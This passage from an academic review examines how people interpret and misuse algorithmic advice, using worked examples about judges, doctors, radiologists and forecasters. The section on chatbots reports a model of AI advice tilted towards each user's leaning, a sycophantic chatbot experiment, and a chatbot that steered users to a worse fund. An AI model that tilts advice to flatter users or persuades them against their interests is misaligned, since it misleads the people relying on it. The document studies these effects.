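| 4 | No | 0.516 | 0.1948 |
| Unlimited | Yes | 0.571 | 0.2143 |
| Unlimited | No | 0.531 | 0.2168 |

When Δ_II is 4, the unaware judge does very slightly better. An aware judge responds to the higher threshold by becoming stricter after both messages. This is the right response after "risky", but it does harm after "safe", where reluctance to override has already made the judge too strict. The unaware judge does not respond to the threshold, so they lose about 0.0003 after "risky" and gain about 0.0005 after "safe" compared with an aware judge who faces the same threshold of 0.516.

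When Δ_II is unlimited, the judge detains practically everyone after "safe", whatever the judge believes about the threshold. Unawareness then has no benefit, and the error after "risky" remains. The designer can also do less to help, because raising the threshold further would make that error larger. Unawareness helps slightly when Δ_II is below about 7 and hurts slightly when it is higher.

All these differences are small. Even with unlimited Δ_II, unawareness raises the loss by only about 1%, while recommendation dependence itself raises it by 14%, from 0.1875 to 0.2143. The designer moves the threshold only a little, so a judge who misses the adjustment makes a small error.

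### Deciding whether to look at the advice

Unawareness can do much more harm when the person chooses whether to receive advice at all. Suppose a doctor reads X-rays, and half of the patients have a fracture. The doctor is right 90% of the time and the software is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Either kind of mistake causes a loss of 1, plus an extra loss of Δ if the doctor made it against the software's advice.

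Out of 100 patients, the doctor and the software will disagree about 42. The doctor is right about 36 of these and the software about 6. When they disagree, the doctor therefore has a 6 in 7 chance of being right. Following the software has an expected cost of 6/7, and overriding it has a felt cost of (1 + Δ) / 7. The doctor follows the software if

(1 + Δ) / 7 > 6 / 7

which means if Δ is greater than 5. The doctor then gives way in all 42 disagreements. This corrects 6 mistakes and creates 36 new ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.

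A doctor who is naive about their own recommendation dependence expects Δ to be zero. They expect to override the software whenever they disagree with it, and so to be right 90% of the time whether or not they look at its recommendation. Looking seems pointless but harmless, so a little curiosity or a mild request from the hospital is enough to make them look. A sophisticated doctor with the same actual Δ expects looking to reduce their accuracy to 60%, and will avoid it if they can.

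The example uses poor software to keep the arithmetic simple, but better software can also do harm. If the software were right 85% of the time, the doctor would follow it in every disagreement once Δ exceeded about 0.6. Accuracy would fall by only 5 percentage points, but a much weaker reluctance would cause this.

Advice can make the doctor feel worse even when it changes no decisions. With the original software and a Δ of 3, the doctor still overrides the advice in every disagreement. But in 6 cases out of 100 the doctor goes against the advice and is wrong, and each of those mistakes feels four times as bad as it would without advice, which raises the average felt loss from 0.10 to 0.28. A sophisticated doctor, unlike a naive one, would take this into account before looking at the advice.

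Whether partial awareness is enough depends on what the doctor cares about. Suppose Δ is 6 but the doctor believes it is 4. They correctly foresee that they would mind being wrong against advice, but wrongly expect to keep overriding it. If they care about that discomfort, they will avoid looking at the advice. If they care only about accuracy, they will see no harm in looking, and their accuracy will fall to 60%.

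In this example, the doctors perform worse with the weak tool even though they know how inaccurate it is and are free to ignore it. An administrator who assumes that a hospital can safely buy such a tool because its doctors can ignore it makes a similar error on other people's behalf.

### What research on self-control adds

Economists have studied the difference between naive and sophisticated people mainly through problems of self-control. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider people who give extra weight to the present. A naive person expects to be patient in future, while a sophisticated person knows they will not be. Both have the same preferences and differ only in what they expect of themselves.

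In one of their examples, a person must miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person gives anything in the future half its normal weight. Without this bias towards the present, they would write the report in the first week and miss the worst film.

The naive person keeps putting the report off. In the first week, missing a film worth 3 today seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. The same reasoning applies in the second and third weeks, so the person misses the best film. A sophisticated person sees in the second week that waiting would mean missing the best film. That loss counts as 6.5, which is worse than missing a film worth 5 today, so they write the report that week.

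A second example reverses the result, because correct pessimism about future behaviour makes the original problem worse. The person has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive person plans to wait for the best film, but gives in during the third week and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person knows they would give in during the third week, so in the second week they would compare a film worth 5 with a future film that counts as 4, and would give in then. Knowing this too, they compare 3 today with 2.5 next week and see the worst film immediately.

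Both patterns appear in the advice examples. A doctor who expects to disregard the software is like the person who expects to write the report next week, since both underestimate the downside of an action because they misjudge what they will do afterwards. A judge who is aware of their recommendation dependence when Δ_II is 4 is more like the sophisticated person with the coupon, since correctly reading "safe" makes them stricter when they are already too strict.

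O'Donoghue and Rabin also argue that only sophisticated people want to restrict their own future choices, for example by joining a savings club that makes it hard to withdraw money, because naive people see no need to. Similarly, only a doctor who is aware of their recommendation dependence would ask the hospital to hide the software's output, or to make their diagnosis final before they see that output. A hospital that made such protection optional would therefore miss many of the doctors who needed it most.

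The comparison is limited because preferences in the self-control examples change as time passes, whereas recommendation dependence changes them when a message arrives. The doctor's error may be closer to projection bias, which is mispredicting one's own future tastes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, treat projection bias as separate from present bias and warn that researchers have sometimes confused the two.

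They also report that naivety has been hard to measure. In principle, researchers need choices that reveal what people predict about their own behaviour, and clean data of this kind are rare. A choice can also look like self-restraint when it is not. Someone who buys snacks in small packets may be guarding against overeating, or may wrongly believe each time that they will not want much. A doctor who never opens the software's report may fear its influence or may just think it is useless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask doctors to predict their own responses and then compare the predictions with what the doctors did.

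### Misunderstanding why information was selected

An algorithm can also help by picking out the most important facts of a case, such as a few lines from a long job application. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study how people interpret such a selection. Their sophisticated reader learns from the facts and from the algorithm's choice to show them, while their naive reader learns only from the facts. This naivety is about the selection rule, so it is unrelated to recommendation dependence.

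Here is their first example, with a story and numbers added. An applicant either has a certificate or doesn't, and has either 0 or 9 years of experience. All four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show the manager only one of the two facts, and the manager guesses the other. The loss is the squared error of the guess, counting a certificate as 1 and no certificate as 0.

The algorithm could always show the experience. The manager then guesses 0.5 for the certificate, and the loss is 0.25. Or it could show the certificate if the applicant has exactly one of the two qualifications, and the experience otherwise. A sophisticated manager who sees "no certificate" can work out that the applicant has 9 years of experience. This manager can always infer the hidden fact from which fact is shown, and so never makes a mistake.

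A naive manager who sees "no certificate" guesses 4.5 years, halfway between the two possibilities, and has a loss of 20.25. This happens in half of all cases. In the other half, the manager sees the experience and has a loss of 0.25, so the average loss is 10.25. Guo and Spiess use the term "price of complexity" for the harm to naive readers from a rule designed for sophisticated ones. Here it is 10, and it grows without limit as the possible difference in experience increases.

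In their other example, both facts vary by the same amount. Suppose the applicant took two tests and scored either 0 or 10 on each. The clever rule shows the first score if the two are equal and the second score if they differ. Again, a sophisticated manager can always work out the missing score, but a naive manager guesses 5 and has a loss of 25.

| Facts about the applicant | Rule | Loss if naive about the selection | Loss if sophisticated about it |
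|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate; 0 or 9 years of experience | Always show experience | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certificate; 0 or 9 years of experience | Clever rule | 10.25 | 0 |
| Two tests, each scored 0 or 10 | Always show the first test | 25 | 25 |
| Two tests, each scored 0 or 10 | Clever rule | 25 | 0 |

With the two tests, a designer planning for naive managers might always show the first score, since no rule would serve those managers better. A sophisticated manager then loses 25 when they could have lost nothing. Guo and Spiess call this gap the "price of simplicity".

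The two-test example depends on a tie, because naive managers do equally well under either rule. A designer could choose the clever rule without hurting them, and the gap would disappear. Scoring the second test 0 or 11 would remove the tie. Always showing that test would then be strictly best for naive managers, with a loss of 25. The clever rule would raise their loss to about 27.6 but would still reduce a sophisticated manager's loss from 25 to 0. The simple rule therefore does hurt sophisticated managers, but in this case the designer can avoid that with only a small increase in naive managers' loss. In the certificate example, the clever rule makes sophisticated managers better off by 0.25 and naive ones worse off by 10.

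Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. If sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones under every rule, this gives the best guarantee for a designer who does not know which kind they have. It is also easier. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the algorithm shows only one fact, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

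One test of the idea used survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated buyer estimated each home's value and other features from the facts an algorithm showed. When the algorithm chose ten facts separately for each home, the naive buyer's loss was 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the loss with no information. With the same ten kinds of fact for every home, the loss was 0.39. Showing all 43 available facts gave a loss of 0.24, which is worse than showing the ten chosen for each home. The algorithm had the home's true value and could choose facts that moved the buyer's estimate towards it, while the full set included facts that moved the estimate away.

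In this test, the simulated sophisticated buyer, who tried to interpret the selection, did worse than the naive buyer. With one fact per home, the sophisticated buyer had a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive buyer. On artificial data that matched the sophisticated buyer's assumptions, the order reversed, with losses of 0.34 and 0.42. Guo and Spiess attribute the reversal to errors in the buyer's model of the housing market. Interpreting a selection helps only if the reader's model is good enough. A judge who is wrong about the recommendation threshold has a similar problem, because they reason carefully from a false premise.

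The same kind of error can arise when a chatbot tilts its advice towards what each user already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a model of two users with opposite leanings. The chatbot moves its advice by β towards each user's leaning, and each user corrects for the tilt they expect, β̂. The advice changes the gap between their decisions by

w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

where w is the weight they give to the advice and Δμ is the original gap. If they expect the right amount of tilt, it has no effect, and the advice brings them closer together by w × Δμ. If they underestimate it, they converge less. By this formula, they end up further apart than they started if they underestimate the tilt by more than half of the original gap.

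### Information value and the penalty for misuse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to compare these errors. They split the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit = information value − misuse penalty

The information value is how much the advice would reduce the person's loss if they used it perfectly. The misuse penalty is how much higher their loss is because they use it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the information value, the person would do better without the advice.

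For some common measures of error, including squared error, Amin and colleagues prove that the penalty equals the average distance between the person's decisions and the best decisions they could have made with the same information. The theorem does not directly cover decisions to release or detain, but the same subtraction gives their penalty. In the table, the penalty is the actual loss minus the loss from using the same advice perfectly.

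| Advice | Information value | Misuse penalty | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, read correctly | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Threshold of 0.5, mistaken for the optimal machine decision | 0.1875 | 0.0781 | 0.1094 |
| Threshold of 0.344, chosen because the designer foresees that mistake | 0.1692 | 0.0110 | 0.1582 |
| Threshold of 0.516, judge unaware of their own recommendation dependence (Δ_II = 4) | 0.1873 | 0.0071 | 0.1802 |
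| Doctor who always gives way to weaker software | 0 | 0.3000 | −0.3000 |

A designer who foresees that judges will mistake the advice for the optimal machine decision removes most of the penalty by giving up a little information (0.018). A doctor who used the software perfectly would never change a decision, so the software has no information value for the doctor and can only make decisions worse.

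Information value depends on what the person already knows, so an algorithm's accuracy alone is a poor guide to it. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, two flags mean an 83% chance, so the two are valuable together. At the other extreme, an accurate AI that only summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read well adds almost nothing.

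Amin and colleagues also study correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own information when the two partly rest on the same evidence. A judge who did not know that the algorithm also used a past arrest would count that arrest twice.

In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Precision, τ, is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a higher precision means a better estimate. With τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's, a person who double-counts has an expected loss of

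1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

If the AI shares less than half of its evidence with the person, advice always helps, despite the double-counting. If it shares more than half, advice helps only when the AI is good enough, with τ_A above (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

For example, let τ_0 and τ_H both be 1 and the overlap be 70%. The person alone has a loss of 0.5. With a weak AI of precision 0.4, the information value is 0.011 and the misuse penalty is 0.025, so the loss rises to 0.514. With an AI as precise as the person, the loss falls to 0.489, which is better than either could do alone. Above a precision of about 1.06, the AI does better alone than the person does with its help.

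Amin and colleagues conclude that, in this model, an improving AI will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps double-counting. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would always have something to add, so the conclusion depends on people not learning to use the advice better. Amin and colleagues suggest training, and displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

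Penalties from different errors do not add up. For a judge who mistakes a threshold of 0.5 for the optimal machine decision, the penalty is 0.078. For a judge whose only error is recommendation dependence, with a Δ_II of 4, it is 0.008. A judge with both errors has a penalty of 0.072, which is lower than the penalty from the misreading alone. The misreading makes the judge too willing to release people after "safe", and reluctance to override partly corrects this. A court that removed the reluctance, perhaps by promising not to blame judges for overrides, would make this judge's decisions slightly worse unless it also explained the threshold.

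## Experiments on what people infer from a recommendation

Someone who mistakes a recommendation for the optimal machine decision has a false belief about a cut-off. A researcher who sees only the person's final choice cannot tell whether they hold this belief, because fear of blame or too much trust in the algorithm could lead to the same choice. Several recent experiments therefore also measure beliefs, usually by asking participants for a probability before and after they see the advice.

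These experiments show how people interpret an algorithm's output, and some of the errors people made resemble those in the theory. But none of the experiments asks people directly whether they assume that advice is the optimal machine decision, and most use predictions, or statements about which answer is more likely, instead of recommendations that name an action.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

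In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied messages produced by a process people do not know (the "data-generating process", or DGP). Each of 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces and reported the probability that each person was over 21 when the picture was taken. After each report, an "AI Assistant" announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. Either estimate could decide whether the participant won a $6 bonus, under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. The data contain 60,252 pairs of estimates, excluding 68 rounds that hit the time limit.

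The assistant's messages came from a model that estimates ages from photographs. The message was "over 21" whenever the model gave that answer a probability above 50%. One group of 189 participants learned nothing about how the assistant worked. The other 188 learned that it used only the photograph, that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it gave the correct message for about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

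On average, estimates moved 7 percentage points towards the message. The size of the move depended on the first estimate, in three ways:

- People hardly moved when the message agreed with a confident estimate. Those who started at 90% or more and then saw "over 21" changed their estimate by 0.8 points on average.
- They moved a long way when the message contradicted a confident estimate. After "over 21", estimates of 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. After "under 21", estimates of 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6%.
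- They moved by only about 8 points when the message contradicted an estimate close to 50%.

Kovach and colleagues also estimated a non-updating threshold for each message, beyond which a message that agrees with the person has no detectable effect on average. The threshold for the "over 21" message was 0.620, so people who already put the probability of "over 21" at 62% or more did not detectably change their estimates on average. The threshold for "under 21" was 0.310, so the same was true of people at 31% or less. Participants kept the same estimate in 78.6% of all rounds, and 32 of them never changed an estimate.

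The thresholds suggest that participants took "more likely over 21" to mean a probability of at least about 62%, when the assistant's actual cut-off was 50%. But each threshold is a bend in a fitted curve, and nobody asked participants what the words meant. The estimate after "over 21" also ranged from 52% to 71% between groups, and only 46.7% of participants showed a clear threshold for both messages.

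Accuracy information changed what people believed about the assistant more than how they used it. Participants who had the information thought "over 21" was correct 70.9% of the time, while those without it thought 65.1%. The true figure was 73.3%. Both groups greatly underestimated how often "under 21" was correct, which was 80% of the time. Those with the information thought 62.2% and those without it 58.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the three patterns appeared in both groups, the thresholds were similar, and the final estimates were about equally accurate.

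An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the message and 66.2% after it, while the assistant was right 76.3% of the time. Someone who copied the assistant every time would have been right more often than nine in ten participants were with its help.

### Three models of how beliefs change

Kovach and colleagues compared three models. The first, which they call quasi-Bayesian, starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The assistant gave the message "over 21" for 82.5% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, so it was 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first estimate by that number. The quasi-Bayesian model lets people give either ingredient too much or too little weight:

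revised odds = k × 2.75^β₁ × (first odds)^β₂

Here k is a general lean towards one answer, β₁ is the weight on the message and β₂ is the weight on the person's own estimate. Both weights are 1 under Bayes' rule. The best-fitting weights were 0.51 for the message and 0.78 for the person's own estimate.

When a message contradicted them, participants made large moves from confident estimates and small moves from uncertain ones. This model predicts the reverse, because it multiplies a person's odds by 2.75. Someone at 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39, and the multiplication raises that probability to only 6.6%. It takes someone at 45% to 69%.

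Under the contraction rule, proposed by Ke, Wu and Zhao, a person associates each message with a typical belief, ρ, and moves a fixed share of the way towards it:

revised estimate = ε × first estimate + (1 − ε) × ρ

After "over 21", the best fit was ε = 0.70 and ρ = 85%. With these values, the rule predicts that people who start far from 85% move a long way, as they do in the data. But it also predicts that someone at 95% drops to 92% after the assistant has agreed with them.

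Weighted inertial updating, a rule that Kovach and Tserenjigmid had developed with Dominiak, avoids this. A person whose estimate already fits the message keeps it. "More likely over 21" fits any estimate of 50% or more, so only people below 50% move, and they go part of the way to that boundary:

revised estimate = w × first estimate + (1 − w) × 50%

The best fit was w = 0.44. In a more flexible version that allows people to read the message as stronger than "at least 50%", the boundary after "over 21" was 68%, and w was 0.59.

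The table compares the models for the message "over 21". The observed changes are averages over ten-point ranges of first estimates. The other rows apply the published estimates to the single starting point in each column.

| Change in estimate, in percentage points | Starting at about 2.5% | Starting at about 45% | Starting at about 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | +29 | +8 | less than 1 |
| Bayes' rule | +4 | +24 | +3 |
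| Quasi-Bayesian model | +7 | +17 | 0 |
| Contraction rule | +25 | +12 | −3 |
| Weighted inertial updating, boundary at 50% | +27 | +3 | 0 |
| Weighted inertial updating, boundary at 68% | +27 | +9 | 0 |

Over the whole dataset, the quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the variation that any model could predict from the first estimate and the message. The contraction rule and the simple inertial rule each captured about 91%, and the flexible inertial rule captured 95%. The simple inertial rule has only one adjustable number, compared with three for the quasi-Bayesian model. But when Kovach and colleagues sorted participants between the quasi-Bayesian model and the flexible inertial rule, about a third fitted the quasi-Bayesian model better.

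The quasi-Bayesian model's poor fit does not prove that participants reasoned badly, because the model assumes that, among people on the same side of 21, the assistant's message is unrelated to what the participant saw in the face. Without that assumption, any change from an estimate strictly between 0 and 100% is consistent with Bayes' rule. A change from exactly 0 or 100% is not, and Kovach and colleagues count such changes against the model. The model still came last when they allowed for the possibility that a participant who reports 0% only means "very sure".

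### What a direct test would need

In the age experiment, the message was the AI's own best guess. Participants who read it that way were right, so the experiment could not have detected the misreading. A direct test needs advice that differs from what the algorithm would decide alone. For the two cut-offs to differ, participants must have private information, and usually one kind of mistake must be worse than the other.

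Suppose predicted risks run evenly from 0 to 100%. As before, the algorithm's own cut-off is 25%, but as an adviser it recommends detention only above 50%. Researchers could tell participants how bad each mistake is and how the risks are spread, then ask what cut-off they think the advice uses. They could also ask how many of 100 defendants labelled "release" would fail to return if released. The correct answer is 25, but someone who mistook the advice for the algorithm's own decision would say 12 or 13.

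A second group would learn the real cut-off. If their answers moved towards 25 and their decisions changed too, that would show the misreading had affected decisions. The researchers would also have to record each participant's estimate of the individual defendant's risk separately from the decision. A participant who puts the risk at 20% and still detains the defendant has not misjudged the risk, and may be showing recommendation dependence.

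Kovach and colleagues propose two parts of such a test for future work. Researchers could ask participants, before they see a face, what "more likely" means mathematically, and could vary the probability that the AI must reach before it gives a message.

### Radiologists and shared evidence

People can also misjudge how much of an algorithm's information is new to them. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various medical conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. With each X-ray, they saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

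Most of the radiologists read different patients' cases in each condition. To see how the AI changed a doctor's view of the same case, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of each case. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

The AI agreed more closely with the specialists than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved towards them, which reduced the average gap between the two by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

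Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model like the quasi-Bayesian one:

log of revised odds = b × AI's evidence + d × log of own odds

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own reading (d). The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they underweighted the AI relative to their own reading, which is called automation neglect. This error alone could not explain why advice sometimes did harm. Someone who gives full weight to their own reading and too little to good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person does at least as well with the AI as without it.

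The harm came from a second error, in which the radiologists double-counted evidence that they and the AI had both taken from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, and it is the same error that Amin and colleagues model as correlation neglect. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction looks like fresh evidence for the condition, and with the estimated weights the radiologist goes up to 50%, higher than either starting figure. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same shadow the radiologist had already seen, so it gave the radiologist little reason to go up.

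In the real data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered the probability. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and showing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate in those cases.

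Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would do best to give many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI.

### Underweighting and over-reliance

These results conflict with the claim that people generally rely too much on AI. The radiologists and the participants in the age experiment both gave the AI less weight than their own judgement, although the AI was more accurate than most of them.

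People can over-rely on an AI in particular cases even if the average weight they give it is low. The radiologist who goes from 40% to 50% has reacted too strongly to the AI, although the weight is only 0.26. In the age experiment, the non-updating thresholds were almost the same whether the assistant was right or wrong, so participants showed little sign of telling good messages from bad ones. The radiologists also varied, and 48% did better on average with the AI.

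A poor opinion of the AI does not seem to be the main reason for the underweighting. Only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people underreacted to confident AI predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Someone who is nearly certain of their own reading has little reason to change it, however good they think the AI is.

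People may use AI differently in a hospital than in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines radiologists who used AI in live practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This could be because they learned when the AI was right or because they developed automation bias.

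### Giving advice the same weight in every case

A single average weight can also hide the fact that the right weight changes from case to case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. They expected people to use a simple average:

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

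with the same w for every product. They call this naive advice weighting. People who do it are naive about when their private information is valuable.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager expects 140 for each. The manager's estimate for the first product is based on a coming promotion that isn't in the algorithm's data, while the estimate for the second is only a hunch. If the manager gives the algorithm 60% of the weight both times, both final forecasts are 116. If the promotion raises sales to 140 and the hunch is worthless, the manager has followed the algorithm too much for the first product and too little for the second. A researcher who looked only at the average weight would see 60% and might miss both errors.

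The experiment confirmed that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, which increased prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for things they alone knew, which reduced error by 34%.

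Knowing an algorithm's inputs may help people less when they look at the same thing it does. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they still double-counted. A manager can see from a list of inputs that the algorithm doesn't account for the promotion, but a radiologist can't see from such a list which details of an X-ray the AI has already taken into account.

### Advice that leans towards the user

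Chatbot advice is also hard to interpret because it may depend on what the user already seems to think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, tested whether such advice drives people further apart. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

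The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this effect, but did not push people measurably further apart than they were without advice. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

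Only unexpected tilt does harm in their model. Suppose two users would make decisions 10 points apart without advice, and each gives the advice half the weight. If the chatbot tilts its advice by 3 points towards each user and both expect this, they correct for it and end up 5 points apart. If they expect no tilt, they end up 8 points apart. With an unexpected tilt of 6 points, the gap grows to 11.

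The results fit this account. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so users may have been accustomed to its tilt, while the more sycophantic version went beyond what they were used to. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, as they should if users learn from experience how much tilt to expect. This evidence about naivety is indirect, since frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

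People do not always correct for an adviser's bias, even when they know about it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Knowing that an adviser is biased may not help someone who cannot tell which of its arguments to discount.

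### The expectation of a near-perfect machine

The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s that people react to automated advice by initially expecting machines to be almost perfect, then quickly losing trust when they notice a mistake.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues in the late 1990s, in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. The preference persisted after they had seen the system make mistakes.

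Recent measurements do not show that people generally believe machines are nearly perfect. In the age experiment, participants given no accuracy information estimated the assistant's accuracy at 67% on average, when it was 76%. They gave their estimates after seeing 160 faces, but had not been told which messages were wrong. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid's accuracy. People may still expect more of other machines, since it is easy to imagine mistakes in guessing ages from photographs.

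People don't always respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave participants the same advice but told some it came from a human and others it came from an AI. Participants changed their beliefs in much the same way under both labels.

A person's opinion of an algorithm's accuracy may also be only weakly related to how they interpret its messages. In the age experiment, participants who thought the assistant was more accurate moved further towards its message when it contradicted them. But they did not seem to interpret "more likely" as a detectably stronger or weaker claim than other participants did. Someone who expects an algorithm to make many mistakes could therefore still interpret its recommendation as the decision it would make alone.

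## Experiments in which professionals receive wrong advice

To find out whether professionals notice when an AI is wrong, researchers give them realistic cases and plant errors in some of the advice. A radiologist might see 40 scans, each with a suggested rating, without knowing that some of the ratings are wrong. The researchers then compare the radiologists' accuracy on the wrongly rated scans with accuracy under another condition.

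The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 80% when an AI gives them the right answer and 45% when it gives them a wrong one. A study that compares right advice with wrong advice finds a drop of 35 percentage points. Of those, 20 are the lost benefit of right advice, and only 15 are harm compared with working alone. Even the 15 points show over-reliance only if the doctors had good reason to trust themselves more than the AI in those cases.

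Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the more informative comparison in the 1990s, between participants who had the aid in the flight simulation described earlier and the half who worked without it. But all the participants were undergraduates, so the experiment didn't test whether trained professionals would also follow wrong advice.

### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

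| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate result over the 40 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, weights them by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

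Wrong suggestions clearly misled many of these radiologists. But the starting figure of about 80% is their accuracy with correct advice, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also notes. Without unaided ratings of the same mammograms, nobody can tell how much of the 60-point fall came from being misled by wrong advice and how much from lacking the help of correct advice.

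The experiment also does not show that the radiologists should have followed the suggestions less often. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and were right in about 62% of cases. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, they would have done better to follow every suggestion, unless they could have learned to recognise the wrong ones.

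In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's findings and once without. On half of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's findings and in 7 of 30 with them. The number of such ratings fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

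In this study, the false findings made inexperienced readers perform worse than they did alone, an effect that Dratsch and colleagues could not establish. Whether these readers trusted the AI more than they should have depends on what they knew about its accuracy. The study is small, with only 90 readings of the scans with false findings in each condition.

An AI can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study measured these omission errors against an unaided baseline, but again there were few readers, and the test set contained unusually many AI errors.

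### ChatGPT with planted errors

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and doctors can choose whether to ask for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested this kind of advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

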